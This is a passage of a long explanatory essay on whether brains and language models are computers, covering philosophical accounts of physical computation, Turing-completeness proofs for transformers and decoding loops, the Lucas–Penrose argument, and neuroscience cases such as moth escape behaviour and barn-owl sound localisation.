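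Piccinini has since extended his account to systems that process continuous quantities, and with Neal Anderson he has proposed a stricter form of mapping. It requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The warming rock fails this test because you can tell from its temperature whether it has reached the first 0 or the second, which you can't tell from the symbol 0 alone. They set out this proposal in a book that Kersten (2026) reviews in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*. Anderson and Piccinini grade computational descriptions as weak, robust or strong, and ordinary digital computers get the top grade because people can also use them to compute. They argue that neural computation can explain cognition but that consciousness probably needs something more.

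Other philosophers think that a computer's states must mean something. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, and its output is at a high voltage only when both inputs are. If high voltage stands for 1 ("true"), the circuit computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0, the same circuit computes OR. Nothing about its wiring makes either reading the correct one. Oron Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* argues for this view mainly from the fact that some systems implement several automata at once in the same physical properties. He concludes that what the states represent must help to determine which computation the system performs.

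In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) sets three conditions for a physical system to compute. The system must implement some formal structure, some of its states must represent things in another domain, and the relations between its states must mirror relations in that domain. In a shop's till, for instance, the displayed total is the sum of the entries, just as the money owed is the sum of the prices. Rocks, hurricanes and stomachs don't compute, in Shagrir's view, because their states don't represent anything. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues instead that a device's response to its inputs depends on its causal organisation, and that the relevant outside facts are causal facts about those inputs, not facts about meaning.

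This disagreement affects how researchers would investigate a brain. If Piccinini is right, they could establish that a circuit of neurons computes before they had any idea what its states stood for, but if Shagrir is right, they would need some idea of that first.

### Two ways to hold the number 86

Maley also requires representation, but adds that only some ways of changing a representation count as computation. Someone who wipes the top half off the numeral 86 on a blackboard, leaving something like "oo", has changed a representation of a number but hasn't computed anything.

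A digital computer holds 86 in binary as 01010110, which means 64 + 16 + 4 + 2. Eight circuit elements hold the eight digits, with, say, five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. An analog computer can hold the same number in a single element at 86 volts. In either machine, warming the elements with a hair dryer or painting them red would not be a step in a computation. A step has to change the voltage, because the voltage represents the number. Maley therefore defines a physical computing device as one that manipulates representations using a mechanism that is sensitive only to the physical properties that do the representing, and that changes only those properties.

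In the analog machine, a higher voltage represents a bigger number, while in the digital machine, five volts can contribute 64 or 2 depending on which element holds it. To add 1 to 86, the analog machine raises its one element to 87 volts, and the digital machine switches its last element from zero volts to five, giving 01010111. If the digital machine's first element flips by accident, 86 becomes 214, whereas an upward drift of half a volt in the analog machine only changes 86 to 86.5. Both machines satisfy the definition, so a brain could literally compute without being digital. A slide rule also satisfies it when someone uses it to multiply, though nobody can program one. Maley therefore rejects Brette's requirement that a computer be programmable, along with the requirement that it be universal.

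On this definition, the claim about the brain could be false. The brain might contain no representations, or the mechanisms that act on them might respond to something other than the property that does the representing. For example, if a neuron's firing rate represented how loud a sound is, but the cells that receive its signals responded only to a chemical by-product that has little to do with the rate, those cells would not be computing with that representation. Maley thinks that real nervous systems meet the definition, with a moth's escape from bats as the main example, but that much of what neurons do is ordinary cell maintenance rather than computation.

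The strictness of the test depends on what counts as a representation, and Maley concedes that neuroscientists use the term loosely. If every state that varies with something else represents it, then the mercury in a thermometer represents the temperature, and almost any nervous system will pass. Showing that the animal uses the state to stand for something is much harder. The claim is falsifiable only if researchers agree on a demanding definition before they test it.

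Computer scientists may also object that many of the abstract machines they study process meaningless letters. One textbook machine checks whether a row of a's is followed by an equal number of b's. Maley replies that lifts, light switches and deadbolts also implement simple automata, and nobody calls them computers. The disagreement seems to be partly about how to use the word "computer". It makes little difference to the argument about brains, because neuroscientists who say that the brain computes nearly always mean that it computes something about the world or the body.

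### Simulating a thing and being a computer

Simulating the brain on a computer would not show that the brain is a computer, though people sometimes argue that it would. Searle accepts that a computer could simulate the brain, at least under some description of it, but points out that the same is true of weather systems and the New York stock market. Nobody concludes from this that a hurricane runs a weather program. Similarly, a word processor simulates a mechanical typewriter very well, but that doesn't mean a typewriter implements a word processor.

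A simulation needs only a description precise enough to calculate with, and the thing described may do no calculating itself, as with Brette's planets. People disagree about whether the brain is more like a planet or the astronomer who predicts its path, and a successful simulation of the brain is compatible with either answer.

Some simulations do the thing they simulate. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, because adding consists of following the right steps to get the right results, and the laptop does that. Simulating a storm, however, doesn't produce rain. So if what the brain does is computation, a sufficiently faithful simulation would do it too, but if the brain's work depends on something else, such as particular chemical processes, the simulation would only describe it.

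A model would count as evidence, then, only if it matched how the brain gets its results. Richmond quotes an early statement of this from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, who wrote that predicting that a rabbit will come out of the hat is not the same as understanding the trick. Weather models often predict the weather without describing the processes behind it, whereas neuroscientists want their computational models to describe the processes that produce behaviour.

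### Can the comparison work without being true?

All the accounts so far assume that if computational explanations of the brain succeed, it is because the brain computes. Richmond rejects this assumption. Engineers study traffic jams with equations developed for fluids, and epidemiologists have proposed using models of disease to study how false news spreads. These models can explain what happens even though traffic isn't a fluid and false news isn't a virus. Hospitals have also improved the way they hand over patients after surgery by copying Formula 1 pit crews, without needing a theory of what makes something a racing car.

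In Richmond's view, neuroscientists borrow from computer science in the same way. They need a language for describing the causes inside the brain and concepts for asking how those causes produce behaviour, and computer science has both. It has ways of ignoring detail, as when engineers call a high current "1" and a low one "0" and ignore the variation in between. It also has algorithms, which connect an input to an output through a series of steps, and results about how many steps a method takes and how it copes with larger problems. In research on colour vision, for example, scientists describe certain cells in the retina as computing $aL(\lambda) - bM(\lambda)$, where $L$ and $M$ are the responses of two types of receptor to light of wavelength $\lambda$, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The formula is useful if it captures what the cells do, whether or not the retina belongs in the same category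 as a laptop.

The rock example isn't a problem here. A neuroscientist who claimed that her model of memory was correct because some mapping existed between it and the brain would, as Richmond puts it, "be laughed out of the lab meeting". Scientists using any kind of model have to specify which parts of it correspond to which parts of the world, and existing knowledge limits their choice. In a 2022 conference abstract with the same title, Richmond calls the question of whether the brain is a computer "taxonomic" and says that neuroscience has little to gain from answering it.

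The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, author of *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), sees comparing the brain to a computer as a useful simplification. In an interview introduced by Cooperrider (2026) in *Why the brain is not a computer*, she discusses analogy as one of science's simplifying strategies, alongside mathematical description and reduction. A brain is too complicated to study all at once, and thinking of it as a computer gives researchers a reason to set aside most of its biology, much as a programmer sets aside the metal in a laptop. The risk is that they forget they have done so. The interview connects the computational picture with the beliefs that machines are about to become conscious and that people will soon upload their minds. People who hold these beliefs may be treating the omitted biology as though it had been shown not to matter.

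The traffic example shows that the success of computational explanations doesn't prove that brains compute, though many philosophers argue that these explanations would hardly succeed so often otherwise. But a successful model does have to get something literally right about the system. Fluid models work on traffic because cars that enter a stretch of road must either leave it or pile up there, and fluids behave similarly. Traffic still isn't a fluid, because a fluid has to be a liquid or a gas. Computers don't have to be made of any particular material, and Maley notes that people have built literal computers out of gears, marbles and Tinkertoys. So if a model correctly describes the steps by which the brain gets from input to output, including what would happen with other inputs, the brain meets most of what Chalmers asks for and is literally a computing system. Piccinini would also want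 to know the system's function, and Maley and Shagrir what its states represent.

Richmond considers the compromise that anything with a successful computational explanation thereby counts as a computer. Richmond calls this a "metaphysical appendix" that adds nothing to the explanation, and warns that it is less harmless than it looks because it would make whether something is a computer depend on researchers' goals and current knowledge. Richmond seems right that the explanations work without it. But the literal claim above rests on the steps the brain takes, which don't depend on anyone's goals, and Richmond's argument gives no reason to think that claim false. A model that only predicts what people will do might use quite different steps from the brain's, in which case it is safer to call the model a simplification, as Chirimuuta does. A model that also predicts what happens when an experimenter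 interferes with one of the steps is much better evidence that the brain takes those steps.

### A language model running on chips

A language model running on chips computes on every one of these accounts, as a single multiplication in a forward pass illustrates. If the prompt had been different, the circuit would have received different numbers and produced their product instead, as Chalmers requires. Engineers built its components to process digits by a rule, and if an overheated chip returns the wrong product it has malfunctioned, as Piccinini requires. The voltages represent numbers, and the components respond to voltage and not to colour, so the circuit meets Maley's condition. The output is related to the inputs as a product is to the numbers multiplied, which is the sort of mirroring Shagrir has in mind. Searle has no objection either, because people use these machines and can supply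 the interpretation he thinks computation needs.

Strictly speaking, the chips do the computing. A model that nobody is running is a stored set of numbers. One group of chips can run several programs at once, and Chalmers suggests that if minds arise from running programs, mental properties belong to a system together with a particular program, rather than to the hardware alone.

These tests don't help decide whether the model thinks, because they test whether a physical process carries out a computation, not which computations, if any, amount to thinking. The same chips would pass just as easily if they were calculating a company's payroll. *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (Searle, 1990) separates the question of whether a machine can think from whether it could think just by running a program. Chalmers, who is far more sympathetic to the idea of machine minds, describes his account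 of implementation as "only half the story", and the easy half. The harder half is to show that the features a computation fixes are the ones that produce a mind.

Computing doesn't count against thinking either. If Maley is right about brains, people do both at the same time.

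## What proofs of Turing completeness show

Some researchers argue that brains are Turing complete, meaning that with enough memory and time they could compute anything computable. Others have proved that language models are Turing complete when software runs them in a particular way. These results seem to imply that the brain is a computer in the computer scientist's sense, and that a language model could do anything a program can do, including think, if a program can think. How much of this follows depends on what "could" means in each case.

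### Could a brain compute anything computable?

The researchers who call the dispute over the word "computer" verbal give two reasons for thinking that a brain could compute any computable function.

The first is that a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program by hand. At one instruction per second, a billion instructions would take more than thirty years, while a laptop can run them in about a second. But Turing completeness doesn't depend on speed. They add that even without paper, a person, like a laptop, is limited only by memory, time and energy.

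This argument works for a person with paper, but it is weaker for a brain on its own. A bigger disk gives a laptop more memory without changing its processor, and paper gives a person more memory without changing the brain. Nobody knows what it would mean to give a brain unlimited memory without changing the rest of it, so it isn't clear which system the idealised claim is about.

The second reason is that real neural circuits can probably do at least as much as artificial neural networks, which can compute any computable function. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a limited range of inputs, though each function needs a different network. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved the stronger result that a single network whose outputs feed back into it can imitate a universal Turing machine.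 Their network stores the whole tape in the digits of a number, so a tape with a million squares needs a number accurate to about a million digits, and a neuron's activity is far too noisy to store a number that precisely.

### Who sets the parameters?

Brette replies in *Brains as Computers* that the phrase "can in theory" assumes a user without mentioning one. He imagines a huge pile of electronic components. For any computable function, someone could in theory use the pile to build a circuit that computes it, but the pile is not a computer. To turn it into one, an engineer would have to add machinery that builds the right circuit when a user gives it instructions.

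The difference is easier to see in symbols. The pile satisfies the first of these conditions, and a universal computer has to satisfy the second:

- For every computable function $f$ there is some arrangement $A_f$ of the parts such that $A_f(x) = f(x)$.
- There is one system $S$ such that, for every computable function $f$, some instructions $p_f$ make $S(p_f, x) = f(x)$.

Hornik's theorem resembles the first condition, as does an older result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They showed in 1943 that networks of simple on-off neurons can compute any logical function if someone chooses the right connection strengths. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, Brette points out that this result depends on dividing the network's quantities into two kinds. The neurons' activity, which corresponds to a computer's states, changes as the network runs. The connection strengths,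 which correspond to the computer's program, stay fixed until the modeller changes them. But a brain has no modeller, and its connections also change as part of its own activity.

Evolution might program the brain, or the brain might program itself by learning, but Brette argues against both. The genome specifies proteins and constrains development, but it contains no map of connections, and natural selection acts on random changes, whereas a programmer writes instructions with a goal in view. Learning follows particular processes, so it can't produce just any arrangement of connections. An imaginary surgeon who could rewire a cat's brain at will might get it to play chess, but the cat can't program itself to do so. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette makes the point more generally, arguing that a device programmed only by its own operation can compute only the functions which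 that operation leads to.

I think this defeats the argument from artificial networks, although Siegelmann and Sontag's network satisfies the second condition, because a user can put a program on its tape. To argue from that network to brains, one would have to show that brains have something like the tape.

Brette's objection is weaker against the pencil-and-paper argument, because people can follow instructions. An employer can hand a clerk any table of rules, and the clerk can work through it. Brette made an exception for such people in his 2022 paper, but in his 2026 book he writes that neither the brain nor a person can literally be a computer, because neither is programmable. His earlier position seems better, though it covers only deliberate rule-following.

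A computer also may not have to be programmable. Brette counts analog computers as programmable machines, and engineers did reprogram the large analog computers of the mid-twentieth century by plugging in cables. But Maley's definition doesn't require a computer to be programmable or universal, and Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine of the 1870s was neither. It added up a set of regular motions with wheels and pulleys and drew a curve of the tide's height. An operator could adjust it for another harbour, but no setting would make it sort a list of names. If it was a computer, a brain could be one without being able to compute everything computable. No one denies that Turing machines compute, even though most of them compute only one function each.

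So the claim that the brain computes doesn't require universality. Brette says discussions generally focus on this claim, rather than on whether the brain is a computer, because the brain isn't programmable. He quotes David Marr, a pioneer of computational neuroscience, who thought the brain was a computer "in a sense" but that saying so without qualification was misleading.

### What a single forward pass cannot do

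Language models are easier to prove things about, because engineers know exactly what operations they perform. The first results concern a limit.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a model reads a list of swaps (the first cup with the third, the second with the fifth, and so on) and must output the ball's final position at once. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so the model can't follow the swaps one by one if the list is longer than that. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, doing all the combining in each round at the same time. This takes only about ten rounds for a thousand swaps, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the model has layers.

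Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs, have names for the two situations. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if the components can count how many of their inputs are on and the number of components doesn't grow too fast. NC¹ allows only simpler components but lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairing method. The cup problem belongs to NC¹ and is as hard as any problem in it. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single forward pass of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ if the numbers inside the network have only modest precision. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most complexity theorists believe, no fixed transformer of this kind can solve the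 cup problem for lists of every length in one pass.

Nobody had proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote, and AI systems have since overturned some other beliefs in the field. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses two of the biggest results. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Neither result settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, and no title in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a list of OpenAI's results up to 7 October 2026, describes one that does. The assumption that they differ therefore still seems to stand in early December 2026, though it is unproven. A proof would make the limit on the cup problem unconditional. If the assumption turns out to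 be false, a single pass might be able to solve the cup problem, though harder problems could still be out of reach.

The limit is also less severe in practice than it sounds. If a network could use thirty of its layers for the pairing method, it could in principle combine about a billion swaps. The theorem rules out a single network that works for lists of every length, but it doesn't show which lists a trained model will get right.

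Writing intermediate tokens removes the limit. The model can write where the ball is after each swap, and the next forward pass then needs only the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out in 2024 how much this helps, depending on how many tokens the model may write before answering:

- If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little.
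- If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve by reading the input once. This includes the cup problem.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, such as the square or the cube, the model can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows that way.

The proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine by writing down, at each step, the machine's new state, what it wrote and which way it moved. The transformer doesn't need a separate tape because it can use attention to look back through this record for what the machine last wrote on the current square. If there is no limit on how much the transformer can write, it can imitate any run of any Turing machine.

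These results explain how a chain of thought could be essential to getting an answer rather than just a commentary on it. But they prove only that a network can use a chain of thought this way. They don't show that training produces such a network, or that the text a real model writes plays this role.

### A machine that only reads and appends letters

It may seem surprising that such a simple loop could compute everything computable. The logician Emil Post studied even simpler loops, called tag systems, and published an account of them in 1943. A tag system has a string of letters and a rule for each letter. In the following example, the rules are:

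- a → bc
- b → a
- c → aaa

At each step, one reads the first letter, deletes the first two letters, and appends whatever the rule for the first letter gives. Starting from aaa:

| String | First letter | Left after deleting two | Append | New string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | a | a | bc | abc |
| abc | a | c | bc | cbc |
| cbc | c | c | aaa | caaa |
| caaa | c | aa | aaa | aaaaa |

Three a's have become five. As the system keeps running, five become eight, eight become four, and four become two. Whenever the string contains only a's, the system next halves their number if it is even. If it is odd, the system triples it, adds one and halves the result. For 3 this gives (3 × 3 + 1) / 2 = 5. The system does arithmetic, although none of its rules refer to numbers and no single step looks like a calculation. Other tag systems, with more letters and suitable rules, can simulate any Turing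 machine.

Autoregressive decoding works in much the same way, with the growing text as both input and memory. A language model differs mainly in that its rule is a whole neural network, it can take in many tokens at once, and it normally reads the most recent text, whereas a tag system reads from the front.

### Checking a universal machine rule by rule

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) uses this likeness in a proof about Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The proof relies on Lag systems, which the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963 as a variant of tag systems. A Lag system reads several symbols from the front of the string, deletes only the first, and appends an output that depends on all the symbols it read.

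A Turing machine can move back and forth along its tape, but a Lag system reads only the front of its string. To reach the other symbols, it rotates the string. If a rule moves the first symbol to the end, $s_1 s_2 s_3$ becomes $s_2 s_3 s_1$, and after enough steps every symbol has come to the front. The system also needs memory that can grow. If every step deleted one symbol and appended one, the string would never get longer, so some of the rules in the proof append two symbols.

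"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" translates a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each of which reads two symbols. It then presents a single prompt that made Gemini apply every rule correctly, with the software always picking the most probable token so that the same input gives the same output. Each step of any computation uses one of the 2,027 rules, so 2,027 successful tests cover every step of a run of any length. An earlier paper by Schuurmans had achieved universality by giving a model an external memory, but there a separate program that parsed the model's output did some of the computation.

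In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the system to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. All but 14 of the rules append a single symbol. They searched for a prompt for Meta's Llama 4 by automated trial and error, feeding back the rules the model got wrong, until it executed all 1,857 correctly. Unlike Siegelmann and Sontag's proof, their proof doesn't need numbers of unlimited precision.

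They then did the same with untrained networks, whose internal numbers were random. A prompt in English would be useless to such a network, so they left it unchanged and trained two small additional networks, one to translate each of the 249 symbols into an input for the random network and the other to translate its outputs back. Once the random network was large enough, this worked for several designs, including recurrent networks, which pass information along from step to step and need no attention mechanism. They conclude that training doesn't give a language model its ability to compute everything computable, but does improve its programmability, which they define as how easy it is to find a prompt that gets the model to do what one wants.

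The random network must do at least a little of the computation, because each symbol has one fixed code wherever it appears, and the network must respond correctly to each pair. But the training used the 1,857 rules as its targets, so it searched for a code under which a random network happens to behave like this particular machine. This resembles Putnam's trick of matching a rock's states to a computation after the fact. It is better in one respect, because the match holds for every rule and therefore for inputs that nobody has tried yet. Once the code is fixed, a user can run any program by writing it into the starting string. The network with its translators, memory and software therefore meets the second of the two conditions above, which the pile of components failed.

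In both experiments, the network serves only as a table that lists what to append after each of 1,857 pairs. A clerk with a printed copy of the table and an endless strip of paper would be just as universal. Most of the power comes from the loop and the growing string. The loop is also unusual, as Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge, because the model reads the front of the string while the software adds the model's output to the far end. No chat product uses this kind of loop, and in training the model learned to add text directly after what it reads.

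Brette's test for a computer is whether it can be programmed. By that test, Llama 4 has a better claim to be a computer than the brain does, because it runs whatever program a human user puts into the string.

### How much depends on the context

Proofs that transformers are Turing complete often assume things that no real model has. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, sort these assumptions into two types. Some proofs let the context window, the text a model can take in at once, grow with the length of the text. Others let the precision of the numbers inside the network grow with it. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof does both. The extra precision is small, since about 20 binary digits can distinguish a million positions and about 30 can distinguish a billion. But any real model has fixed precision and a fixed context window.

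Cui and colleagues argue that a proof of this kind covers a family of models, with bigger models for longer inputs, so it doesn't establish Turing completeness. They compare it with a classic result about circuits. For any problem that an algorithm can solve, there is a circuit that solves it for inputs of 10 digits, another for inputs of 11, and so on. This doesn't show that a single circuit can handle inputs of every length. Brette made a similar complaint about brains, but his was that each new function needed a new arrangement, rather than each new input length.

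They therefore consider a fixed model together with a fixed method of deciding which text it sees at each step, which they call context management. The results vary a great deal with the method:

| How the software handles long text | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a summary | No more than a machine with a fixed amount of memory |
| Reads from the front and appends one token | What a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input |
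| Reads from the front and appends one or two tokens | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use the first method, summarizing, when a conversation gets too long. After a summary, whatever the system keeps of the earlier text must fit into one window, and a window can be filled in only finitely many ways. So the system can't, for example, check whether two strings are identical if they can be arbitrarily long, because some different first strings will leave the same text in its window.

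If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ ways to fill the window. A machine with that many states is finite, but no task anyone sets is likely to need more. A laptop is also finite, and computer scientists still call it universal because they imagine adding memory. Whether the same reasoning applies to a model depends on whether the added memory leaves the system the same. A bigger disk doesn't alter a laptop's processor, but on Cui and colleagues' view, a model with a longer window is a different model. An external memory is more like the disk. Many current products let models write files and read them back later, so they are closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

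But if the software around a model is powerful enough, we can't learn anything about the model from the result. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is Turing complete whatever network it contains. A coin-flipping machine with access to Python wouldn't qualify, since something has to write the right program. But for each computable function we could choose a network that always calls the right program, and it would be strange to credit that network with the computation.

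Turing completeness concerns only whether a system can compute a function under some encoding. A proof of it doesn't show whether a model can learn a solution, extend it to new cases or use it reliably, which are the abilities people usually have in mind when they ask whether a model can reason.

### From universality to thinking

The proofs show that, given the right prompt and enough memory, Llama 4 can carry out any procedure that a computer can, one short output at a time. This refutes one argument that language models can't think, which is that a system that only adds one token after another could never carry out a long procedure in which each step depends on the last. Anyone who believes that language models can't think needs a different reason, such as what they have learned, how they work, or something about thinking that no computation can provide.

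It is tempting to go further and argue as follows:

1. Thinking is computable, meaning that there is some program such that anything running it thinks.
2. A language model can run any program, given the right input.
3. So a language model can think.

Many philosophers reject the first premise. Even if it is true, it follows only that some input would make the model run the thinking program, not that the model runs it when someone asks for help with a tax return. To find out which program the model runs in that case, one has to examine what it is computing.

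The second premise is also true of the untrained networks, once they have their translators. So if the argument showed that Llama 4 thinks, it would show that a network full of random numbers does too. It would show the same of the clerk's printed table, and of systems that no one would call thinkers. The Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, is Turing complete. The OpenAI papers on Fortnow's list include one on universal computation in the equations that describe moving fluids. Universality therefore can't be what distinguishes a thinking system from these.

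Thinking also doesn't seem to require universality. People think without paper, even though their memory is then quite small and they can lose track of a calculation after a few steps. A proof that a particular chatbot had only a finite memory wouldn't show that it can't think, because a person without paper presumably has only a finite memory too.

Other researchers have reported that language models fail at planning, logic and correcting their own mistakes. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that because the models are universal, these failures can't be due to inherent computational limits and must instead be failures to find the right prompt. This is true in a sense, but the same reasoning would excuse an untrained network's failure to plan, since some input exists that would make it succeed too. For a hard enough task, the "right prompt" might have to contain a complete planning program,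 written by someone who already knew how to plan. When people ask whether a model can plan, they want to know what it does with an ordinary description of the problem.

A proof of universality also puts no limit on how long a computation takes. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with one another. Any universal machine could do this by checking every group of 300, but there are far too many groups, and nobody knows a much faster method. (Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open on 3 December 2026.) In the same way, a model that imitated a thinking program one rule at a time might need centuries to produce a thought, whereas the claim that a model thinks is about what it does in the seconds or hours it runs.

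### Do minds surpass Turing machines?

A few writers have argued instead that the human mind can do things no Turing machine can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made this argument in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work. If they are right, the brain can't be an ordinary computer, and no program could fully reproduce human thought.

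They start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any system $F$ of axioms and rules that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), covers basic arithmetic, and has proofs that a machine can check. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G$ that in effect says "$F$ does not prove this sentence". If $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G$, so $G$ is true. Now suppose that a mathematician's ability to recognise truths is equivalent to some such system $F$. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true, although $F$ can't prove it. So the mathematician's ability isn't equivalent to $F$ after all. The same reasoning applies to any other such system.

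Gödel's reasoning shows only that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove that conditional itself. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician also has to know that $F$ is consistent. A system that captured everything a person could recognise as true in mathematics would be so complicated that the person might be unable to tell whether it contained a contradiction. Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Lucas replied that people are fundamentally consistent, because they give up a belief when they notice that it leads to a contradiction. But a machine could also revise its beliefs in this way, and people could be consistent without knowing it.

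Gödel himself drew the more cautious conclusion that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems no human could ever solve. He thought his theorem didn't settle which. Nobody has convincingly shown that people can solve a class of problems that no algorithm can.

The recent successes of AI in mathematics don't refute Lucas and Penrose. Aaronson notes that the labs' proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Theorems proved this way, such as the result about VP and VNP, follow from axioms by mechanical rules, and Lucas and Penrose never denied that a machine could find such proofs. They argued that a machine couldn't recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, and people haven't shown that they can do this for themselves either.

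If Lucas and Penrose were right, it would matter more for whether the brain is a computer than for whether language models think. Some of what mathematicians do would not be computation in Turing's sense, so Penrose has looked for physical processes in the brain that no algorithm could reproduce. But hardly any human thinking involves Gödel sentences. For example, working out which train to catch from a timetable is thinking, and a Turing machine can do it.

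## Evidence from neuroscience on whether brains compute

Once researchers agree on what counts as computing, experiments can show whether a particular part of a nervous system does it. Maley's definition helps because it specifies the kind of mechanism to look for, one that changes representations and responds only to the property that does the representing. Maley uses a moth as an example.

### A moth that listens for bats

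Noctuid moths can hear the ultrasonic calls that bats use to hunt them. The biologist Kenneth Roeder found that sensory neurons in the moth's ear send more electrical pulses, or spikes, per second when a call is louder. The moth turns and flies away from a faint call, but flies erratically or folds its wings and drops when the call is loud. On Maley's interpretation, this firing rate represents how close or how loud the bat is, and the circuits that drive the wings use it to determine how the moth escapes.

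On Maley's account, the moth should dive if an experimenter makes its sensory neurons fire rapidly in a silent room. The account would be wrong if the moth flew on as before, or if it still dived in response to loud calls while the experimenter held the firing rate low. In either case, the wing circuits would be responding to something other than the firing rate, so this would not be a computation on the rate.

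*Discrepancies in the spiking threshold and frequency sensitivity of nocturnal moths* points out that a loud bat far away and a quiet bat nearby can sound the same to a moth. If the firing rate represents closeness, a moth that dives from a loud, distant bat has misjudged the distance. If it represents loudness, the moth judged the loudness correctly but dived unnecessarily. Recordings of the spikes can't show which description is correct.

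The firing rate may also not be the only thing that matters. According to *Adaptive auditory risk assessment in the dogbane tiger moth*, each ear of a noctuid moth has two of these neurons, one about 20 decibels less sensitive than the other, which is a hundredfold difference in sound intensity. Since intensity falls with the square of distance, the less sensitive neuron should start to respond at roughly a tenth of the bat's distance when the other one starts. So the dive could depend on which neuron fires, not on how fast. Researchers also think the moths use the rate of the bat's calls, which rises as the bat closes in. Some other moths have only one such neuron per ear and escape about as often as moths with four. *Early erratic flight response of the lucerne moth* describes a species that flies erratically even when the calls are quiet and the bat is far off.

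Maley's description is therefore too simple, but the complications don't count against the claim that the moth computes. Each is a proposal about which property of the signal the wing circuits respond to, and experiments can test these proposals against one another.

### Locating a sound

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. If the ears are a distance $d$ apart, sound travels at speed $c$, and the source is at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the difference in arrival time is roughly

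$$\Delta t = \frac{d \sin\theta}{c}$$

If a person's ears are 20 cm apart and sound travels at 343 metres per second, sound from directly to one side reaches the nearer ear about 580 microseconds (millionths of a second) before the other. For a source one degree from straight ahead, the difference is about 10 microseconds. People can notice a shift of about one degree, although a single neural spike lasts around a hundred times longer than this 10-microsecond difference.

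In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for neurons to do this. Imagine a row of neurons that each receive a signal from both ears and fire most when the two signals arrive together. The nerve fibres that carry the signals act as delay lines, because a signal takes longer to travel along a longer fibre. Suppose a sound reaches the right ear at time 0 and the left ear 200 microseconds later:

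| Neuron | Delay from left ear | Delay from right ear | Left signal arrives | Right signal arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | 300 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 5 | 400 | 0 | 600 | 0 |

Neuron 2 fires most because its fibres exactly cancel the time difference between the ears. If the sound came from straight ahead, neuron 3 would fire most. The row converts the time difference into the position of the most active neuron, and later circuits can use that position to turn the head.

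Barn owls, which can catch mice in complete darkness, have a circuit like this. When Andrew Moiseff and Masakazu Konishi played sounds to owls through earphones, the owls turned their heads in the direction that matched the time difference between the ears. Catherine Carr and Konishi then traced the fibres in the owl's brainstem. Fibres from the two ears enter one structure from opposite sides, and the further a signal travels into it, the later it reaches the neurons there. These neurons respond most when signals from both ears arrive together. Jeffress had worked out the design about forty years earlier without seeing any such anatomy.

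Mammals seem to locate sounds differently. In 2001 David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer reported that many of the neurons involved in guinea pigs respond most to time differences between the ears that are larger than a guinea pig's head can produce. Such neurons would be poor markers of particular directions. But their firing rates change steeply as a sound source moves near the midline, so the brain could work out the direction by comparing total activity on its left and right sides. Researchers also disagree about what causes the delays. A 2002 gerbil study found that blocking inhibitory signals shifted the neurons' preferred time differences, which suggested that inhibition sets them. A 2015 gerbil study attributed them instead to the electrical properties of the neurons themselves.

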